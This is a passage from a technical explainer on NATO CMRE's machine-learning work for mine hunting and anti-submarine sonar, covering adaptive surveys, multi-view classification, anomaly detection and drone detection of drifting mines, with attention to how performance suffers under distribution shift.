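Williams, Vermeij and colleagues later ran an adaptive survey on a vehicle at sea, described in *In situ AUV survey adaptation using through-the-sensor sonar data* (2012). In the 2019 trials off Tellaro, MUSCLE also adapted its survey at sea, but it changed the spacing of its tracks and kept their direction.

With a 40-metre blind strip on each side of the vehicle and a sonar range of r metres, a pair of tracks covers a band 3r − 40 metres wide. The search box was 1,212 metres wide, so it needed four pairs whether r was 120 or 130. The software set r to 120, which added no tracks and made the coverage overlap at long range, where detection was weak.

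In one test, Yordanova and Gips deliberately set the expected range to 145 metres, although the sonar recorded nothing beyond 130. A fixed plan left 4.4% of the box uncovered. The adaptive survey corrected the range after two tracks and left 0.18% uncovered, but it needed an eighth track, which made the route 14% longer.

When the expected range was correct, adapting the spacing lowered the average estimated risk from 0.811 to 0.769 in the worst-covered part of the box, which made up nearly 30% of the data. Average risk across the whole box fell from 0.622 to 0.606, but Yordanova and Gips found a similar difference between two surveys along identical tracks. These figures are estimates from the risk map, and the trials did not count how many targets each survey found.

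Yordanova and Gips also write that strategies for dealing with ripples and currents have worked at sea. They cite the centre's 2016 study of strong currents but give no results. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second through the water has to point about 19 degrees away from its course to stay on track when a current of 0.5 metres per second runs across it. Running the tracks parallel to the current avoids this, but a round trip then takes about 12% longer than in still water.

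A current usually forms ripples that lie across its flow, so tracks parallel to the current also cross the ridges at right angles. If waves or an earlier current formed the ripples, the best course for dealing with the current could be a poor one for dealing with the ripples.

### Why another angle helps

A cylinder can cast the same shadow as a sphere when seen from the end, but it casts a much longer one when seen from the side. In the 1990s, the centre studied how much a classifier gains from such differences. For *Automatic Target Classification Using Multiple Sidescan Sonar Images of Different Orientations*, Zerr, Stage and Guerrero simulated the shadows of ten shapes, including mines and the weights that anchor floating mines. They trained neural networks to recognise each shape from a height profile, which they calculated from the length of the shadow along the object.

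They then tested the networks on 12,000 simulated objects, including artificial stones. If a network identified a stone as one of the ten shapes, that counted as a false alarm. The table shows how often the networks identified a target's exact shape when given all the views together.

| Views of each object | Correct at a 10% false alarm rate | Correct at a 20% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41.6% | 71.4% |
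| Two, 5° apart | 64.4% | 73.1% |
| Two, 45° apart | 66.9% | 85.2% |
| Two, 90° apart | 75.7% | 90.7% |
| Three, 45° apart | 82.4% | 92.0% |

At the higher false alarm rate, a second view from almost the same direction added little, while one at right angles to the first cut errors by about two-thirds. At the lower rate, even views 5 degrees apart helped, probably because the random noise differed between them. A second view can therefore help both by averaging out noise and by showing another side of the object. For a round target such as a truncated cone, only the averaging helps, because its outline is the same from every direction.

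The best results came from a network that required views at a fixed angle to each other and couldn't classify an object if one view was missing. Running a separate network on each view and averaging the outputs avoids this problem. But with views 90 degrees apart, this method identified 79.9% of targets at the 20% false alarm rate, compared with 90.7% for the fixed-angle network. A vehicle that chooses its course during the survey can't guarantee the angle, so it may have to use the less accurate method.

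Zerr and colleagues simulated a seabed without ripples and assumed that a detector had already found every object. When they added more noise or made the height measurements coarser, the advantage of two views disappeared. A second view may therefore help least when the images are noisiest, and the vehicle might do better to go closer.

### Independent and shared failures

If two looks at the seabed each miss 40% of targets and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If both looks miss the same targets for the same reason, together they still miss 40%.

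Most searches probably fall between these cases. Suppose half of the missed targets, 20% of all targets, lie too deep in mud for the sonar to reach. Each look must then miss a quarter of the other 80% to give an overall miss rate of 40%. The second column of figures in the table shows the result if the misses among that 80% are independent.

| Looks | All misses independent | Half of first-look misses permanent | All misses permanent |
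|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 21% | 40% |
| 4 | 3% | 20% | 40% |

In the middle case, the second look finds 15% of all targets, and the third finds less than 4%. The centre's risk map treats every failure as independent, so after four looks it would show a 3% risk when the true risk was 20%.

Distribution shift can also cause a classifier to reject a mine from every angle if its training data included no mines of that shape. Changing the vehicle's heading over seabed ripples removes one cause of misleading images, but the classifier still lacks examples of that shape.

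### Handing a contact to another vehicle

MUSCLE surveys from tens of metres away. BIONDo inspects a contact with its acoustic camera from 15 metres or less, so a ripple shadow that caused an error in MUSCLE's classifier is less likely to affect the inspection.

BIONDo first has to find the contact again, and errors in both vehicles' positions make this harder. If the errors are independent and have standard deviations a and b, the combined standard deviation is √(a² + b²). For example, standard deviations of 3 and 4 metres combine to 5 metres.

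At its maximum range, the camera covers about 4 metres on either side of BIONDo's heading. If the combined sideways error is 2 metres, a straight approach will bring the contact into view about 95% of the time. At 5 metres, this falls to 58%. Restoring it to 95% would require searching a strip about 20 metres wide, which would take three passes.

A large error can also lead BIONDo to the wrong object. On a rocky seabed with 400 mine-like objects scattered at random over a square kilometre, there is a 12% chance that another one lies within 10 metres of the contact. If that object is a rock and BIONDo finds it instead of the contact, an operator may dismiss a real mine.

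In *An Operational Concept for Correcting Navigation Drift during Sonar Surveys*, Hunter, Connors and Dugelay describe how position errors build up during long surveys. Pailhas and colleagues give two error figures for BIONDo's navigation unit, the better of which is 0.04% of the distance travelled. Even at that rate, a vehicle would be 24 metres off after 61 kilometres if its errors never cancelled. It can surface for a satellite fix, but that interrupts the survey.

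The vehicles also need a common way to describe their tasks. For the 2022 trials off Portugal, the centre used a draft standard called the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer (CATL), which a NATO research group had developed. It defines types of task, such as mine identification, and a small set of messages for assigning them and reporting progress. A central planner can assign the tasks, or vehicles can take unassigned ones themselves.

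The centre's communications network, C3MRE, passed these messages between the participating nations' systems. It also displayed the vehicles on a shared map, along with a mine-like contact reported by the German test centre WTD71. Pailhas and colleagues say this made joint missions possible without extensive preparation. They don't report how many tasks the vehicles completed or how many messages were lost, so the trials showed that the standard could work but not how reliably.

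### The data fusion cell in 2025

By 2025, the centre was building STANAG 4817, NATO's broader standard for controlling uncrewed systems, into the same network. CMRE is the lead author of the standard's volume on maritime systems. CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations* reports that more than 200 vehicles and sensors connected to the network during REPMUS 25 and Dynamic Messenger 25, two exercises off Portugal that September, and that the network handled several thousand messages a minute.

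The centre also provided a prototype data fusion cell, which managed all the mine warfare data from the exercises. According to Ocean News' *north.io Ocean Data Platform Delivers Breakthrough Capability in Naval Mine Countermeasures*, the centre's staff worked in the cell at Sesimbra with the company north.io, a minesweeping squadron and NATO's mine warfare centre of excellence. Commander Andreas Montag, who led the mine countermeasures unit, praised the speed and precision of north.io's data platform.

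Such a cell could save a vehicle a trip by showing that another nation's vehicle had already surveyed a rippled area from a better angle. The staff could recognise two reports of the same object only if the positions agreed closely enough. The published accounts don't cover whether any trips were saved this way or whether combining the data helped find more mines.

### Time, battery and communications

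Every extra look delays the ships waiting to use the channel. Williams's algorithm limits the number of tracks in case the battery runs out before the vehicle has covered the whole area. If each inspection takes ten minutes, checking 250 false alarms in a square kilometre would take almost 42 hours, so a classifier that performs poorly on a new seabed can use up the time that close inspection was meant to save.

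Underwater communication is slow. At an assumed 1,000 bits per second, a 200-bit message with a contact's position and score takes a fifth of a second to send. An uncompressed 300-by-300-pixel image chip at eight bits per pixel takes 12 minutes. CATL includes compact message formats for such links, but a short message leaves out most of the evidence a person would need to check the classifier's decision.

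Sometimes the best response is to leave the area. Yordanova and Gips write that some areas are "unhuntable", and Dugelay and colleagues suggest using the risk map to decide which areas ships should avoid if there is no time to search them again.

### A sonar for buried mines

Changing course cannot make MUSCLE's sonar reach a deeply buried mine, because sediment absorbs high-frequency sound too quickly. As a rough example, suppose the sediment absorbs half a decibel per wavelength and sound travels through it at 1,700 metres per second. At MUSCLE's frequency of 300 kilohertz, sound travelling to an object 30 centimetres down and back would lose about 53 decibels, leaving one part in 200,000 of its power. At 20 kilohertz, it would lose less than 4 decibels.

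The centre has been developing a high-resolution low-frequency synthetic aperture sonar for this reason. It has a two-dimensional grid of individually controllable transmitters and another of receivers. The receiver grid can separate echoes by height as well as by horizontal direction, so it can collect three-dimensional data. Low-frequency sound can also enter an object, and the returning echo may help distinguish a mine from a rock.

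Low frequencies make fine detail harder to obtain. A sonar's finest range resolution is roughly c/2B, where c is the speed of sound and B is the width of the frequency band. MUSCLE's 60-kilohertz band gives about 1.3 centimetres. A sonar centred on 20 kilohertz can't use a band that wide, and with a 10-kilohertz band it would resolve about 7.5 centimetres.

Dugelay and colleagues described the sonar as a prototype still under construction in 2019. In 2018, the team began calibrating its transmitters at Loch Goil in Scotland and tested the sonar from the rail at La Spezia, where it produced the first images of relevant objects. They saw "great potential" in those images but did not report a detection rate for buried mines or a search with the sonar on a free-swimming vehicle.

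CMRE doesn't say whether the low-frequency sonar was among the new sonars in its 2025 trial, SEPIEX25. Even if the sonar works well, its classifier will need its own training data. MUSCLE's archive contains little information about how a buried mine looks at low frequency, so the centre will have to rely on new trials and simulated echoes.

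## Does the same problem arise with submarine echoes and drifting mines?

The centre's scientists also train software to recognise submarine echoes and to spot mines drifting on the surface. In both tasks, the background can change during a single mission, and data on real targets are hard to collect.

### How a submarine classifier works

MUSCLE's sonar examines objects tens of metres away, while a low-frequency active sonar searches for submarines several kilometres away. A ship or buoy sends out a powerful ping, and a ship or underwater vehicle tows a line of hydrophones (underwater microphones) that records the echoes. *Unsupervised active sonar contact classification through anomaly detection* (Stinco, Tesei and LePage, 2023) describes a run in which the target was about 6 kilometres away, so its echo took 8 seconds to return.

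The centre designed its SLICTA array with hydrophones in groups of three because a single line can't distinguish sounds from its left and right. The software combines the hydrophones' signals to isolate the sound from each direction, then uses a matched filter to find copies of the transmitted ping. A detector marks echoes that stand out from the surrounding sound, and the software cuts out a short recording centred on each one. It turns each recording into a spectrogram, an image of how the echo's energy is spread over time and frequency.

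A spectrogram of a submarine echo contains less information than a sonar image of a mine. A mine-hunting sonar can combine many pings because the object stays still, but a submarine's echo changes too much between pings, so the classifier has to classify each echo from one ping. The anti-submarine ping also covers a narrower band of frequencies, which limits the detail.

### Substitute submarines

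Echoes from real targets are extremely expensive to collect, and a classifier needs examples from every angle. The echoes are also hard to label, because at 6 kilometres a 2-degree error in direction shifts an echo's apparent position by about 200 metres, which could be enough to confuse the target with a nearby rock.

The centre's scientists therefore used an echo-repeater, a device that picks up the ping and sends back an artificial echo. In the run with the 6-kilometre target, the research ship *Leonardo* towed the echo-repeater, and *Alliance* towed the sonar. The echo-repeater provides a target in a roughly known position, but it introduces its own distribution shift. A real submarine reflects sound from many parts of its hull, and the combined echo varies with the angle. A network trained on the repeater's echoes could learn features that a submarine's echoes don't have.

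Stinco, Tesei and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Object Classification for Low-Frequency Active Sonar using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a CNN on echo-repeater data from two sea trials and tested it on a third, in different locations and conditions. The CNN significantly reduced false alarms and outperformed the centre's earlier classifier, which used hand-picked features. This test was stricter in one respect than Gerg and Williams's test of their mine classifier, which split the data by date and so did not guarantee new locations. But the abstract gives no detection or false alarm rates, and without a comparable score from the training sites, the result doesn't show how much performance fell in the new location.

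### Learning the background instead

Stinco, Tesei and LePage tried to work around the shortage of targets by using anomaly detection. The software learns only what clutter looks like and reports anything sufficiently different. Clutter here includes echoes from the seabed and coast, and the noise of passing ships.

The method describes each spectrogram with 32 numbers. Ten of them summarise how its energy is spread over time and frequency, and the other 22 describe the number, size and position of its separate bright patches. A clustering algorithm sorts the clutter examples into groups with similar numbers. For each group k, the software stores its share of the examples α, the centre μ and the typical spread σ of each feature. It then gives a new echo with features f a similarity score:

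ρ = Σ over groups k of α_k × Π over features j of K[(f_j − μ_jk)/σ_jk]

K is a bell-shaped function that is close to 1 when a feature is near the group's centre and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. If ρ is below a threshold, the software labels the echo as a target.

Stinco, Tesei and LePage tested this on one run of about two hours, which produced 2,098 contacts. They trained the algorithm on 800 randomly chosen clutter contacts, about as many as the sonar collects in 40 minutes. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴⁰, it correctly labelled close to 80% of the target contacts and mislabelled close to 10% of the clutter. The sonar collects almost 20 contacts a minute, and in an ordinary search nearly all of them are clutter, so there would be about two false alarms a minute. The software would need to check whether suspicious echoes persist over several pings before alerting anyone.

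The CNN did better on the same run, but it needed weeks of labelled data from two trials. Stinco, Tesei and LePage warn that a supervised classifier like this "can easily fail" in an environment missing from its training data. Their comparison doesn't show this, and the CNN's results on the third trial suggest that it can work in at least some new places.

### When the background changes

An anomaly detector learns from clutter alone and needs no examples of submarines, so if the clutter changes, it can flag ordinary echoes as anomalous.

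This example takes K to be exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the group's centre in spreads, and ignores the group's share α. An ordinary clutter echo that is about one spread from the centre on all 32 features has a similarity of about 10⁻⁷, far above the threshold. If the ship reaches a different seabed where every feature shifts by 2.5 spreads, the similarity of a typical clutter echo falls to about 10⁻⁵⁰, and the software labels the echo as a target. Several features also measure related things, so an echo that lasts longer can change all five timing features, and the software counts each change as separate evidence of a target.

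The remedy is to learn the clutter again, which takes less than an hour and doesn't require anyone to label targets. The centre's scientists propose doing this several times during a mission, but the published test didn't include it. The 800 training contacts came from the whole run, so they included clutter from the same times and places as the test contacts. This matters because the ship was approaching a large area of strong clutter, which was roughly 4.5 to 7.5 kilometres away at the start and very close later. A fairer test would be to train on the first 40 minutes and measure performance on the rest.

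Relearning also risks teaching the software that a submarine is part of the background. The method is meant to prevent this by discarding very small groups and the 20% of contacts farthest from the centre of each remaining group. But the minimum group size is only 1–5% of the average. With 800 contacts and 32 initial groups, the average is 25, so the rule removes only groups of about one contact. The sonar sends about 100 pings in 40 minutes, so a submarine that returned an echo from most of them could form a group large enough to survive, and the software would then treat its later echoes as clutter.

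### How much does a new environment cost?

To measure this, Kuijf, van Heteren and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO simulated environments that differed in water depth, sediment and how sound speed varies with depth (*Evaluation of a Machine Learning Approach for Underwater Target Classification*, 2024). They used air-filled steel spheres as targets and granite spheres as clutter, all 10 metres across.

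They then trained networks on data that left out one kind of environment, and tested them on that environment. They also refined these networks with local data, and trained others on local data alone. The table gives the AUC of their CNN in some of these tests.

| Environment left out | No local data | Refined with local data | Trained only on local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow water, constant sound speed | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
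| Shallow water, winter | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shallow water, summer | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Coarse clay | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Very coarse sand | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Water 50 metres deep | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Water 1,500 metres deep | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Sand was harder than clay even for a CNN trained on local data, which scored 0.81 on sand and 0.92 on clay. Unfamiliarity had a separate effect, as scores on both sediments fell by 0.09 or 0.10 without local data. The centre has published no comparable measurement for seabed mines.

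Networks didn't always perform worse in a new environment. At a depth of 1,500 metres, the network trained without local data did best, perhaps because its much larger training set mattered more than local examples.

Some of the measured loss may come from the test itself. The networks without local data were tested on a whole class of environments, while the others were tested on each environment separately. If the class-wide test pooled echoes from different environments, the pooling could have lowered the AUC, as it did for Gerg and Williams's power-spectrum network. Also, the granite spheres were always 1 metre above the bottom, while the steel ones could be at any depth, so a network might have learned to recognise an object's position instead of its material.

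Local training used up to about 720 labelled objects in each environment, half of them targets, which nobody would have on arriving in a new area. Kuijf and colleagues suggest adding simulated target echoes to sonar data recorded there, much as SeeByte's software inserts simulated mines into images of the seabed. They also expect anomaly detectors like the centre's to do worse in a new environment, but didn't test one.

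### A mine a few pixels wide

MUSCLE looks for mines on the seabed, so the centre began a separate project on drifting mines in early 2024. Willett, in *NATO's CMRE develops AI-enhanced capability for detecting drifting mines*, describes two ways drones could be used. A long-range drone based on shore could check reported mines and look for new ones, or a ship could launch a drone to search the surrounding water.

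CMRE's *Getting the Drift* reports that a mine seen from 100 metres up is "only a few pixels". At that height, a camera with a 90-degree horizontal field of view covers a strip of sea 200 metres wide. If its pictures are 4,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 5 centimetres. A mine with 30 centimetres visible above the water would be roughly six pixels across and fill about 36 pixels, compared with about 660 for a half-metre object in a MUSCLE image.

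At 25 metres, the mine would be 24 pixels across, but the strip would be only 50 metres wide, so the drone would need four times as many passes. From 100 metres, each picture also contains more than 300,000 patches the size of the mine. Even if the software mistook only one patch in a million for a mine, it would raise about 20 false alarms a minute at one picture a second.

Metin Pekkaptan, who leads the project, lists reflections, temperature and lighting as further difficulties. Sunlight glinting off waves can hide a mine or leave small dark gaps that resemble one. The pattern of glints depends on the wind, the height of the sun and the direction of the camera, so turning a drone around can change the background it records. Clouds change the contrast between a dark mine and the water.

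Infrared cameras don't need daylight, but they have a similar problem with temperature. A metal casing may be warmer than the sea in the afternoon and cooler before dawn, so the mine changes from a bright dot to a dark one. When the casing and the sea are at about the same temperature, the mine can disappear from the image. A network trained only on afternoon images could miss mines at night even if the camera recorded them clearly. Combining infrared with ordinary images, which CMRE describes as the next step, would help most when the two cameras fail at different times.

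### What the drone trials demonstrated

The centre held its DRAVEX24 trial off La Spezia in mid-December 2024, with five days of tests at sea. According to Willett, the team combined two types of sensor to detect, identify and track drifting mines. *Getting the Drift* describes a ten-day trial, possibly the same one, in which drones photographed test mines from several angles. The team collected about 50 gigabytes of data in one day and was using it to train AI models.

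At 5 megabytes each, 50 gigabytes would hold 10,000 pictures, but many of them could show the same few mines under the same sky. As with repeated sonar passes, holding out all the pictures from some days, or better still from another sea, would be a fairer test than a random split.

In September 2025, the centre demonstrated ASTROFLY, a drone with onboard software for recognising floating mines, during two exercises off Portugal. The centre reports that in Istanbul that October, a drone working autonomously "successfully detected, tracked and reported" the positions of drifting mines.

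None of the centre's accounts of these trials gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. They also leave out the number of mines, the wave height and whether the team retrained the software between sites. The demonstrations show that a drone can find and report a drifting mine without help, but not how often it would miss one in rougher water or different light.

In Belgium, the Royal Military Academy's *Drifting Mines* project, which ran from September 2023 to November 2024, aimed to collect performance data of this kind. Its premise was that existing mine countermeasures are poorly suited to detecting drifting mines.

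### How quickly can the software adapt?

All three tasks involve distribution shift, but the conditions change at different speeds, and the software can measure different parts of the change.

| Task | What varies | How fast | What the system can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mines | Seabed, water, mine shape and burial | Between sites or along a track; water can change within a day | Image quality, texture and ripple direction |
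| Submarine echoes | Seabed and coastal echoes, sound paths, ship noise, the submarine's angle | Within a two-hour run | Features of the clutter, learned again in under an hour |
| Drifting mines | Waves, glare, daylight, temperature, viewing angle | Glare from one picture to the next; daylight over hours | Brightness, glare and altitude, in principle |

The submarine software can adapt most directly, because it can learn the new background from the echoes it is already collecting. A sudden jump in the share of anomalous echoes would also be a useful warning that the clutter had changed. A rise from 10% to 60% within a few minutes, for example, would be far more likely to come from a change in the clutter than from many submarines.

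For drifting mines, learning the background over 40 minutes would be too slow because glare changes faster than that, so the training images need to cover many kinds of light and sea. The drone can quickly inspect a suspicious dot by dropping to 25 metres, whereas MUSCLE usually has to turn round for another pass or send BIONDo. But if the drone leaves the inspection until later, it has to keep track of the mine, because a current of half a metre per second would carry the mine 300 metres in ten minutes.

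As with MUSCLE's risk map, measuring the background doesn't show how many targets the software misses. To measure that in new conditions, the centre would have to put an echo-repeater or a test mine in the water.
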